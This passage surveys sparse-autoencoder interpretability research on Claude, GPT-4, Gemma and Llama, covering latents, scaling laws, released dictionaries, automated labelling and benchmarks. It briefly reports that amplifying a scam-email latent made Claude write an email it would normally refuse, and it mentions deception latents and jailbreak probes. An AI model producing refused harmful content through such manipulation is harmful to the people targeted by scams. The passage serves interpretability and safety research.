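The best-known latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. To test it and three others, the researchers had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of each latent from 0 (irrelevant to the proposed label) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched the labels well, while weaker ones were less specific. The bridge latent also responded to descriptions of the bridge in languages such as Japanese, Russian and Greek, and to photographs of it, although the SAE's training data contained only text.

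These four latents were hand-picked, so the researchers also compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus could explain the latents significantly better than the neurons on average. For 82 per cent of a random sample of latents, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent, so the SAE's latents were not simply copies of individual neurons.

To test whether latents affect behaviour, Templeton and colleagues fixed a latent at a chosen value while the model ran. When they set the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest observed value, Claude described itself as the bridge. In the same week, Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of Claude altered this way.

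Another latent responds to errors in computer code. It activates on mistakes such as dividing by zero and on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. When the researchers set it to a high value on correct code, Claude predicted an error message. When they set it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, Claude predicted the output the correct program would have given, and with a slightly different prompt, it rewrote the code without the mistake.

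Most of these interventions used values well outside the normal range, so they show that a latent can drive a behaviour, but not how much it normally contributes. To measure that, the researchers set latents to zero on ordinary prompts. One prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and Claude correctly preferred "Sacramento" to "Albany". The five latents that most weakened this preference when removed represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are plausible steps towards the answer. The Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on the prompt, so a researcher looking only at the strongest activations would have missed it. Templeton and colleagues called the example "somewhat cherry-picked". On some other prompts, the method found mostly latents for words in the input or output.

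They also found latents related to deception, power-seeking, biological weapons and scam emails. Forcing the scam latent to ten times its maximum made Claude write an email it would normally refuse to write. The researchers warned against reading much into the existence of these latents, because a model that has read about lying will have some representation of lying whether or not it lies. They said they had not shown that any latent was useful for safety. Later that year, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) described these steering experiments as qualitative.

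### How much of Claude the SAEs missed

About 65 per cent of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, meaning that they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. The remaining 12 million or so did not cover all the information in the model. Claude could list every London borough, for example, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of them.

Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often it appeared in text. Templeton and colleagues estimated that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents. The reconstruction can still contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own, since several broader latents together can pick it out. Larger dictionaries also divide concepts more finely. One San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE corresponded to two in the middle one and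 eleven in the largest.

The researchers could measure how often a latent's label fitted the text that activated it, but had no rigorous way to measure how often the latent failed to activate on text that fitted its label. They also had no direct measure of success. Training optimized for accurate reconstruction and sparsity, but they did not know how well this combination tracked interpretability or how best to balance the two.

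### OpenAI's SAEs on GPT-4

OpenAI published its results on 6 June 2024, about 15 months after it released GPT-4. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream activations for 40 billion tokens, taken five-sixths of the way through the model. They used the TopK rule, which avoids the shrinkage caused by an L1 penalty.

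Only 7 per cent of the latents in this SAE were dead, compared with up to 90 per cent in tests without countermeasures. Most of the reduction came from starting each latent with the same direction in the encoder and the decoder, and from adding a loss term that trained the dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones had missed.

Gao and colleagues also measured how the error falls as training compute rises. The published curve, Gao and colleagues' scaling law for GPT-4, is

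L = 0.09 + 0.056 · C^(−0.084)

L is the reconstruction error, scaled so that always guessing the average activation scores 1 and a perfect copy scores 0. C is the compute used to train the SAE, as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. The formula gives these values:

| SAE training compute, as a share of GPT-4's pretraining | Error L |
|---|---|
| One billionth | 0.41 |
| One ten-millionth | 0.31 |
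| One hundred-thousandth | 0.24 |

The exponent of −0.084 means that ten times as much compute removes about 18 per cent of the error above 0.09, and halving that error takes about 3,800 times as much. The constant 0.09 is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, if the curve held that far. Gao and colleagues had not expected this remaining error, and suggested that some of the activation may be unstructured noise or have a structure that SAEs do not capture.

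A lower error does not guarantee better features. The researchers called comparisons along this curve "arguably unprincipled", because an SAE with more latents to choose from can reconstruct more easily even if those latents are not meaningful. They also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed wider SAEs to reach the same error.

To measure the effect of the SAE's errors, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at the chosen layer with the SAE's reconstructions and ran the rest of the network as usual. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of its compute. The same SAE scores 98.2 per cent on an older measure, where 0 is the model's performance with the activations set to zero and 100 is its normal performance. Gao and colleagues preferred the compute comparison because setting the activations to zero damages a model so badly that even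 a poor reconstruction scores well. The 10 per cent figure shows that the SAE left out information the model uses, but it does not mean that GPT-4 lost 90 per cent of its abilities, since prediction improves slowly with compute.

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) describes a latent for phrases about flaws, especially in people, and others for technical concepts such as algebraic rings. OpenAI said that many latents were still hard to interpret and that it had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid. It thought a full map of a frontier model might need billions or trillions of features.

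### What outsiders received

| | Anthropic, Claude 3 Sonnet | OpenAI, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Model released | 4 March 2024 | March 2023 |
| SAE results published | 21 May 2024 | 6 June 2024 |
| Description of the method | Yes | Yes |
| Examples of text that activates latents | Yes, in the paper and on interactive pages | Yes, in an online viewer |
| Code | No | Yes |
| SAE weights | No | Only for SAEs trained on GPT-2 small |
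| Model weights | No | No |
| Model size | No | No |

Anthropic said that, for safety and competitive reasons, it kept Claude 3 Sonnet proprietary and left the units off some of its plots. OpenAI released more, but its viewer showed only passages that OpenAI had run through GPT-4. Researchers outside the two companies could not test a latent on new text, remove it from the model, or look for cases where its label failed.

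Outsiders could still examine the published evidence, including a plot in *Scaling Monosemanticity* of the ratings for the bridge latent at each activation level. In the post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an outside reader used that plot to work out that the median passage activating the latent was irrelevant to the bridge on Anthropic's own scale. Anthropic's label therefore describes the latent's strongest activations rather than its typical ones. Templeton and colleagues had argued that this matters little because strong activations affect the model's behaviour most. Settling the dispute would require removing just the weak activations and observing the output, which only Anthropic could do.

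OpenAI's method was easier to test because outsiders could apply it to other data. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained TopK SAEs on embeddings of astronomy and computer science abstracts, where each embedding is a vector that summarises a whole abstract. The error again followed a power law in compute, with exponents of −0.11 and −0.16 depending on the number of active latents. This supports the general pattern, but outsiders still could not check OpenAI's 10 per cent estimate, the numbers in its GPT-4 law (including the 0.09 floor), or Anthropic's comparison of random latents with neurons in Claude.

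### Volunteer SAEs for GPT-2 small

Outside researchers who wanted an SAE they could run had to train one or get one from someone who had. In 2023, Samuel Marks published some dictionaries for small open models, along with training tools. In February 2024, three months before Anthropic's paper on Claude, Joseph Bloom released a set of SAEs covering every layer of GPT-2 small in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Bloom did the work in a training programme for AI safety researchers, with money from small grants and donors.

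Bloom's set has 12 SAEs with about 25,000 latents each. They were trained on 300 million tokens of text, according to the download page, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, which also lists the training settings. OpenAI's largest SAE had about 680 times as many latents as one of Bloom's and was trained on about 130 times as much text. But Anthropic and OpenAI had each published results for a single layer of a commercial model, while Bloom's set let researchers follow features from one layer to the next.

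Because Bloom had published the method, a reader found a mistake in it within a day. The training used ghost gradients, a technique meant to revive dead latents by giving them an artificial learning signal. Bloom's code first applied ReLU, which set a dead latent's negative input to zero, so the latent's encoder received no signal. Bloom ran further tests, concluded that the SAEs were still quite good, and posted a correction.

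Other groups added sets for the same model. Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can browse latents and the text that activates them, lists a set for attention outputs from March 2024 and a set from Apollo Research, a safety organisation, from May. Apollo trained its SAEs to preserve the model's predictions instead of only reconstructing its activations, which requires running the rest of the model during training. OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs followed in June. Researchers could now compare several dictionaries of one model, made by different methods, on any text.

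Researchers working with GPT-2 small were still studying the smallest version of a model from 2019. Gao and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on both GPT-2 small and GPT-4, and tended to find more complex features in GPT-4, including some that responded to the same concept in several languages.

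## Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, 2024

While volunteers were training SAEs for GPT-2 small, much more capable open-weight models became available. Meta released the first Llama models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers in February 2023, and Google followed a year later with a family of smaller models called Gemma. By the end of July 2024, anyone could download Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 or 405 billion parameters, or Gemma 2 with 2, 9 or 27 billion. Both families included chat versions that follow instructions, so outside researchers could now look inside an open model for the causes of behaviour familiar from commercial chatbots, such as refusing a request or inventing a fact.

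The smaller models needed little hardware to run. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 8B takes 16 gigabytes and fits on one GPU, while the 70-billion version takes 140 gigabytes and needs at least two large ones. Activation patching requires little more than running the model, but SAE research also requires someone to train the SAEs. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) said the cost of training a full set limited research outside industry. Earlier SAE work on modern models had mostly covered the residual stream at a single layer.

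Two sets of sparse autoencoders released in 2024 each covered every layer of a modern model. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in July for Google's Gemma 2 models, and a group led from Fudan University in Shanghai released Llama Scope in October for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

### What Gemma Scope covers

Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B: the combined output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP block, and the residual stream after both. A residual-stream SAE shows which features are present at a given depth, and the other two help identify which block added them. The team considered full coverage essential for ambitious uses such as circuit analysis, which traces features from one block to the next.

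| Model | Layers | Widths at all three sites in every layer | Extra widths, residual stream only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 16,000 and 65,000 | 32,000 to 524,000 at layer 12; 1 million at layers 5, 12 and 19 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 16,000 and 131,000 | 32,000 to 524,000 at layer 20; 1 million at layers 9, 20 and 31 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | None | 131,000 at layers 10, 22 and 34 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | 42 | None | 16,000 and 131,000 at layers 9, 20 and 31 |

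Covering the two smaller models fully at two widths takes (26 + 42) × 3 × 2 = 408 SAEs, most of the main release. The main release has more than 30 million latents, though many probably overlap. The team trained versions of each SAE with different sparsity penalties, which brings the total to over 2,000. It also released transcoders for the 2B model's MLP blocks, and Anthropic later used them in its public circuit-tracing tool.

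All the SAEs use the JumpReLU rule with an L0 penalty, which makes the thresholds hard to train. A tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the number of active latents on a given token unchanged, so the ordinary gradient is zero and cannot guide training. Across many tokens, however, raising a threshold slightly switches its latent off on tokens where the latent's score was just above the old value. The training method estimates how many such tokens there are from the scores in a narrow window around the threshold. A wide window gives a steady but biased estimate, and the resulting SAEs reconstruct less accurately, while too narrow a window makes the estimate so noisy that the thresholds do not train at all.

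### The cost of Gemma Scope

Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20 per cent as much compute for Gemma Scope as was used to train GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. They trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text, compared with 300 million for Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs.

One SAE with 131,000 latents took relatively little compute. The team could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, so 8 billion activations would take about 24 hours. The project needed a lot of compute because the team repeated this work for dozens of layers, three sites, several widths and several levels of sparsity.

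Storage was another obstacle, because the team saved Gemma's activations on the text and then trained many SAEs from the saved copies. At four bytes per number, 8 billion activations from one site in one layer of the 9B model take up about 100 tebibytes. The whole project saved about 20 pebibytes, or roughly 22 million gigabytes. The team estimated that keeping the activations for 10 to 100 days still cost at most a tenth as much as generating them again. Training a single SAE on the 9B model without delays also required reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk.

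Google published the SAE weights under a licence that lets others reuse and adapt them. It trained the SAEs on text from the same proprietary mix it used for the first Gemma models, so outsiders cannot repeat the training exactly.

### How well the SAEs reproduce Gemma

Lieberum and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had not agreed on how to measure the quality of an SAE. In their main test, they replaced Gemma's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured delta loss, the resulting increase in the model's prediction loss. Gao and colleagues had made the same substitution in GPT-4.

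Delta loss fell as the SAEs used more latents per token, and wider SAEs had lower delta loss at the same number of active latents. Residual-stream SAEs had higher delta loss than attention or MLP SAEs, even though their relative reconstruction errors were similar. This is probably because every later layer depends on the residual stream, while one block's output is only a small part of it.

A wider SAE can represent more concepts, but it also divides concepts more finely and may use latents for common combinations of concepts it already represents. The release includes extra widths partly so that other researchers can study this. Of the kinds of text the team tested, the SAEs did worst on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, probably because they were trained mostly on English text.

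In Gemma 2 2B, the transcoders caused more delta loss than MLP SAEs of the same sparsity, the reverse of what earlier work on GPT-2 small had found. Lieberum and colleagues suggested several possible causes, including differences in model architecture and mistakes in one of the two implementations. Until the cause is known, researchers cannot assume that findings about transcoders in GPT-2 small hold for newer models.

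People also rated how interpretable the latents were in JumpReLU, TopK and one other SAE design, using SAEs with 131,000 latents at three layers of the 9B model. The ratings differed little between designs, and so did the results when a language model tried to predict activations from written explanations. These comparisons suggest that JumpReLU did not make latents harder to understand, but they did not test whether the latents are useful for a practical task. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues later criticised the field's reliance on proxy measures of unclear practical relevance.

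The most useful test for outside users may have been the one on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Lieberum and colleagues applied SAEs trained on the base model, which has had only pretraining, to conversations with the chat model. The increase in loss was almost as small as with SAEs trained on the chat model itself, but the reconstruction error was noticeably larger. They tentatively suggested that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next token. If so, base-model SAEs could miss features specific to chat even when the increase in loss is small.

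### Llama Scope

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes a comparable set built without DeepMind's storage. It covers all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B at four sites: the residual stream, the attention output, the MLP output, and a transcoder for the MLP block. Each site has two dictionaries, with 32,768 and 131,072 latents. The training text came from SlimPajama, a public collection.

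A calculation from these dimensions gives the size of the set. Llama's residual stream has 4,096 numbers, and each dictionary has two matrices, the encoder and the decoder. Leaving out the small offset terms:

32 layers × 4 sites × 2 widths = 256 dictionaries

Narrow dictionary: 2 × 4,096 × 32,768 ≈ 0.27 billion parameters

Wide dictionary: 2 × 4,096 × 131,072 ≈ 1.07 billion parameters

Whole set: 128 × (0.27 + 1.07) ≈ 172 billion parameters

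By this calculation, the 256 dictionaries have about 172 billion parameters in total, compared with 8 billion in the model they describe. At two bytes per parameter, the full set would take up about 344 gigabytes. A user rarely needs all of it, and one narrow dictionary takes up only about half a gigabyte, but producing the full set required training all 256.

He et al. reduced storage needs by generating activations during training instead of saving them all in advance. The model filled a temporary buffer, the SAE trained on half of its contents in random order, and the model then refilled it. They reported that this method can train an SAE on an 8-billion-parameter model with a single A100, a GPU common in university clusters. However, training an SAE of a second width at the same site means running Llama over the text again. The method let a university group train individual SAEs, but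 a full set still required hundreds of training runs.

The Llama Scope team started from OpenAI's TopK rule and made three changes. One was to rank latents by the product of their score and the length of their decoder vector, because a latent's contribution depends on both. OpenAI's method instead resets every decoder vector to length one after each training step. The OpenAI version did much worse in a direct comparison, but the team suspected a bug in their own copy of it and left the question open.

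They also began training with 4,096 active latents per token and lowered the number to 50 over the first tenth of the run. In one test without this gradual reduction, the latents did not begin to activate until about a third of the way through training. Both runs ended with the same error, so the reduction mainly saved time.

After training, Llama Scope replaced the limit of exactly 50 latents per token with a threshold that lets through 50 on average, which turns a TopK SAE into a JumpReLU one. A latent no longer drops out just because others on the same token are stronger. The change had almost no effect on reconstruction quality.

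The new SAEs needed about 50 active latents per token to match or beat the reconstruction of older SAEs, which used ReLU and an L1 penalty and needed about 150. They were no easier to interpret. GPT-4o rated 768 latents from the two kinds on how consistent their strongest activations were, and the ratings did not differ significantly. The researchers checked some of these latents by hand and judged about 10 per cent of them uninterpretable. Both checks used only the strongest activations, so they reveal little about what weaker activations mean.

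The researchers also tested the SAEs on two uses they had not trained them for. The training passages were at most 1,024 tokens long, so He and colleagues tried 166 documents of 8,192 tokens. In the last part of these documents, the reconstruction error was 12 per cent higher than on the training data, and the average number of active latents rose from 50 to 55. Users can therefore expect somewhat, but not drastically, lower accuracy on long documents.

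The other test used about 4,000 real chat histories and the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Except in the last layer, the SAEs worked about as well as on the base model. For one wide SAE halfway through the network, delta loss was 0.162 on the base model and 0.090 on the chat version, which means that using the SAE lowered the probability the model gave the correct next token by roughly 15 and 9 per cent. Predicting chat text may simply be less sensitive to errors, so He and colleagues did not conclude that the SAE suited the chat model better. Together with the Gemma results, these results made it reasonable to study chat models with SAEs trained on base models.

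### SAELens and Neuronpedia

Decode Research's *SAELens*, a free library by Bloom and others, makes released SAEs easier to use, much as TransformerLens did for models. A user can load a Gemma Scope SAE by its name, layer and width in a few lines of code, then pass activations through it. The library can also train new SAEs. It works with any model written in PyTorch, the most common framework for such research, including models that TransformerLens does not support.

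Neuronpedia is a website for people who do not want to run anything themselves. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created the site, which at first collected explanations of neurons from volunteers. *Announcing Neuronpedia* (March 2024) reported the project's shift to SAEs and a year of funding from the Long Term Future Fund, which funds AI safety work. Visitors can browse latents, test them on new text and use them to steer a model. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* emphasises that none of this needs a GPU.

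Neuronpedia hosts Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and DeepMind's later Gemma Scope 2. By late November 2026, the site offered search over 50 million latents and other vectors. A researcher can cite a particular latent by its page, and a reader can try it on a new sentence within seconds.

Neuronpedia's labels are less stable than the latents they describe. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) notes that a label can change at any time and has no version number or date. The researchers therefore published a copy of the labels they had used so that others could repeat their analysis.

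### Automated labelling

Thirty million latents are too many to label by hand, so EleutherAI built a system to automate the work, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2024). The system runs the model and the SAE over 10 million tokens and records where each latent activates. Llama 3.1 70B then receives 40 short passages for each latent, with the activating tokens marked, and describes what the passages have in common. The researchers estimate that this costs about $200 per million latents.

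Checking the labels costs much more, especially with simulation, the scoring method OpenAI used for GPT-2's neurons. Paulo and colleagues proposed cheaper tests with simpler questions. In detection, the language model reads whole passages and picks out those that should activate the latent. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that should activate the latent.

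| Test | Cost per 100,000 latents with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 |

At these rates, labelling 30 million latents would cost about $6,000, and checking the labels by detection with Llama would cost about $176,000. Small projects can pay more per latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 on 540 latents, including $45 on scoring. That is around 9 cents per latent, compared with Paulo and colleagues' estimate of about 0.6 cents for labelling and detection.

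Fuzzing and detection take less compute than simulation, but they agreed with human ratings about as well or better. When people judged how well the labels of 81 latents fitted particular passages, their ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

A label can still be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", for which "the word stop" is too broad and "stop after don't" is too narrow. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest activations tend to be narrow and miss weaker ones, while labels based on the whole range can become too vague to be useful. A user who searches Neuronpedia for a concept may therefore miss a relevant latent or find one that activates in fewer cases than its label describes.

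Some latents are easier to describe by their effects. One latent in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern. For such cases, Paulo and colleagues devised a separate score based on how the output changes when a researcher intervenes on the latent. High scores on the ordinary tests also require careful interpretation, because *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that such measures do not distinguish a trained model from a random one.

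EleutherAI and Neuronpedia published the resulting labels for several Gemma Scope dictionaries, so later users did not have to pay for them again.

### Latents for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used the existing Gemma Scope SAEs to study why a chat model sometimes admits that it does not know a fact and sometimes invents one. They did the work in a training programme for AI safety researchers. It was not entirely independent of DeepMind's project, because the two lead authors had tested Gemma Scope before its release and two of its makers were co-authors.

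The researchers asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right, and "unknown" if it got them all wrong. For each latent, they calculated how often it was active on the last token of known names and of unknown ones. The latent's separation score is the difference between these two rates, so a latent active on 90 per cent of unknown names and 5 per cent of known ones scores 0.85. To find general latents, they chose those whose lowest score across the four kinds of name was highest.

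The best candidates were in the middle layers. One latent responded to unknown names of every kind, including the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". Another responded to famous names. Both also behaved as expected on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Known names are probably more common in training text, so on this evidence alone the latents could be tracking how familiar names are rather than what the model has learned about them.

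Ferrando and colleagues therefore tested whether the latents affect behaviour. They gave the 2B chat model 100 questions about unknown names, some of which it already declined to answer. When they added the unknown-name direction to its activations, it declined almost all of them. Strengthening the known-name latent slightly lowered the refusal rate. In one example, the unmodified model declined a question about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, but it invented an answer when this latent was strengthened.

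These additions were about twice the usual length of the residual stream vector, large enough that they could have pushed the model into an unnatural state. In another test, which avoids this problem, the researchers altered the model's weights so that no block could write in the unknown-name direction. Refusals fell sharply, so the model seems to rely on this direction when it declines to answer.

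They also found part of the mechanism. In Gemma, as in models studied earlier, some attention heads move facts from the last token of a name to the end of the prompt. These heads attended less to unknown names than to known ones. Strengthening the unknown-name latent reduced their attention to known names too, which would make it harder for the model to retrieve the facts it had.

The SAEs were trained on the base model, but the refusals came from the chat model, which suggests that chat training used a distinction the base model already had. Ferrando and colleagues found similar latents in Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope, so the result did not depend on one company's model or one group's SAEs. Steering had weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama than in Gemma 2 2B.

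In a related experiment, they looked for latents whose activity just before a chat model answered differed between right and wrong answers. The best one, from an SAE that Bloom had trained on an earlier Gemma model, separated the two with a score of 73, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. It also responded to ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown facts. At that score it would miss many errors, but it was a plausible starting point for detecting them.

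### Goodfire's SAEs and its retired service

*Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (September 2024), from the interpretability start-up Goodfire, introduced a website where visitors could chat with Llama 3 8B, see which latents had influenced a reply, and turn them up or down. The site used one SAE, applied to the residual stream at layer 19.

Goodfire trained this SAE on the chat version of Llama and on a large collection of real conversations. SAEs trained on web text also learned interesting features, but Goodfire judged those SAEs less suitable for chat. It suggested that many features that control a reply are active on the special tokens that mark conversation turns, which web text lacks. This qualifies the more reassuring results from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, because an SAE trained on ordinary text may reconstruct a chat model's activations well and still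 lack some of the latents most useful for changing its behaviour.

When a visitor changed a latent, the website added the SAE's reconstruction error back to the result before the model continued, so anything the SAE had failed to capture stayed the same. Even so, some latents had strong effects while others that looked very similar did almost nothing. Suppressing a behaviour often required changing several near-duplicate latents at once.

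In January 2025, Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* offered two SAEs for download. The one for the 70-billion-parameter model takes activations from layer 50 and has an average of 121 active latents per token. It let outsiders study features in a much larger model than Gemma Scope or Llama Scope covered, but only at one layer, so they could not use it to follow a computation across layers. Goodfire also offered a hosted service, Ember, that let researchers study the 70-billion-parameter model without several GPUs of their own.

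In February 2026, Goodfire announced that it had retired its hosted demo and the API, which let other programs use the service. Researchers who had downloaded the newer SAEs could keep using them. But the download release did not include the SAE behind the original demo, so outsiders could not reproduce what they had found there with the same latents. While the demo ran, Goodfire also filtered out many features it considered harmful, and invited safety researchers to ask for them.

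Neuronpedia is also a hosted service, but outsiders depend on it less. It published its code and 4 terabytes of data in March 2025 (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*), so another group could run a copy if the site closed. In late November 2026, the site still listed Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B.

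## Tests of the released dictionaries, 2025 to 2026

Gemma Scope and Llama Scope were public, so researchers who had not trained them could measure how well they worked. In early 2025, several groups compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks, and the simpler methods usually did better. Others asked whether an SAE's good scores depend on anything the language model or the SAE itself has learned.

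### Detecting and steering known concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma Scope on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers of each. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels. GPT-4o-mini wrote passages containing each concept, and the researchers added passages without it. The detection task tested whether a method could identify the passages with the concept, even among decoys that used a related word in another sense. The steering task tested whether a method could make Gemma include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions.

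One of the rival methods, difference-in-means, finds a direction for a concept by taking the average activation over passages with the concept and subtracting the average over passages without it. To detect the concept in new text, a researcher takes the dot product of each activation with that direction. To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
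|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe (a classifier trained on activations) | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting the words in the passage | 0.914 | Not tested |
| SAE latent chosen by its Neuronpedia label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled passages | 0.917 | 0.157 |

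The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, one each for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

Poor labels account for most of the gap in detection. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and chose the latent that best separated the training passages, the SAE's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. That is only slightly better than counting words, which requires no access to the model. They acknowledged that Neuronpedia's labels often describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

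However, better selection did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering, so a direction that detects a concept well may do little to make a model express it.

The labelled passages cost less than $0.00006 each, or under a cent for the 144 that each concept needed. Methods that learn from such passages are therefore far cheaper than training a dictionary, but they work only for concepts the researcher has thought of in advance.

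### Probes with and without SAEs

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested detection more broadly, collecting 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and training probes on Gemma 2 9B. Ordinary probes used the whole activation on the last token, while SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 Gemma Scope latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. The researchers hoped that using a few meaningful inputs would make a probe less likely to learn accidental patterns, especially from scarce or unreliable data.

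Reporting only the best of many SAEs would have exaggerated their value, so the researchers chose the method that did best on one part of the data and measured it on another. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options and compared the results. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes also gave no overall advantage when the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples or made one class rare. In a direct comparison on data with randomly flipped labels, SAE probes did no better than ordinary probes. The core results held for Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope.

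SAE probes often did worse when the test text differed from the training text. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a single latent separated the English examples almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. Its score fell to 0.64 on French translations, and it did not activate on the French phrase.

The latents revealed flaws in the datasets. One latent for ungrammatical text activated on sentences labelled correct in CoLA, a standard grammar test. Many of those sentences were ungrammatical, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25 per cent of a sample of CoLA's labels. An ordinary probe then found the same kind of error. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the lead researchers described this as a pattern in which early results favoured SAEs but the advantage disappeared once they had built a strong baseline.

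A Google DeepMind team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025 in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues. Seven of the eight authors had helped make Gemma Scope. The team trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested them on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) of kinds absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, and SAE probes did worse. The team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority because of this and parallel work. Two of its members had also co-written the 113-task study, so the two results are not fully independent.

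Samuel Marks, who had published some of the early open dictionaries, argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce probes that generalise better. The experiments tested a separate claim, that a classifier works better when it depends on a few sensible concepts. A DeepMind researcher replied that the team had also considered failures on other tasks, such as removing dangerous knowledge, and flaws in the SAEs themselves. In the researcher's view, the size of the gap still mattered, because an SAE that had found the right concept should at least have come close.

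Another commenter suggested that the model's concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from the benchmark's. An SAE could then capture the model's concept and still perform worse than a probe that had learned the benchmark's. A better test would be to predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse.

### SAEBench

These studies each tested one or two uses. SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues released in March 2025, combined eight kinds of measurement. Some assess the SAE directly by measuring how well it reconstructs activations, how well a language model can explain its latents, and how often a specialised latent takes over part of a broader one's role. Others assess how useful the SAE is for probing, making a model forget something, removing misleading correlations, and changing one fact or concept without disturbing others. Readers can browse the results on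 Neuronpedia.

The team also trained SAEs of different designs for comparison, and Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight of these designs on their probing tasks. The designs were published between October 2023 and December 2024, and newer ones tended to perform slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Random networks and frozen SAEs

A high benchmark score is weak evidence that an SAE has learned a model's features if an SAE that could not have learned them scores nearly as well. Researchers have built such SAEs for comparison by leaving one part of the system random.

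| Comparison | What stays random | What can still learn | What a tie with the normal SAE would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random transformer | The language model's weights | The whole SAE | The score does not depend on what the model learned |
| Frozen decoder | The latents' directions | The encoder | The score does not depend on learned directions |
| Frozen encoder | The patterns that latents respond to | The thresholds and the decoder | The score does not depend on learned patterns of activation |
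| Soft-frozen decoder | The directions' starting points, which they must stay near | The encoder, and the directions within that limit | Small adjustments to random directions are enough |

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in several settings, SAE latents from untrained networks received interpretability scores similar to those from trained ones. A likely reason is that even a random network gives each word its own vector, so an SAE can learn latents that respond reliably to certain words. An easily labelled latent may therefore reflect a pattern in the text without showing that the model learned or uses it.

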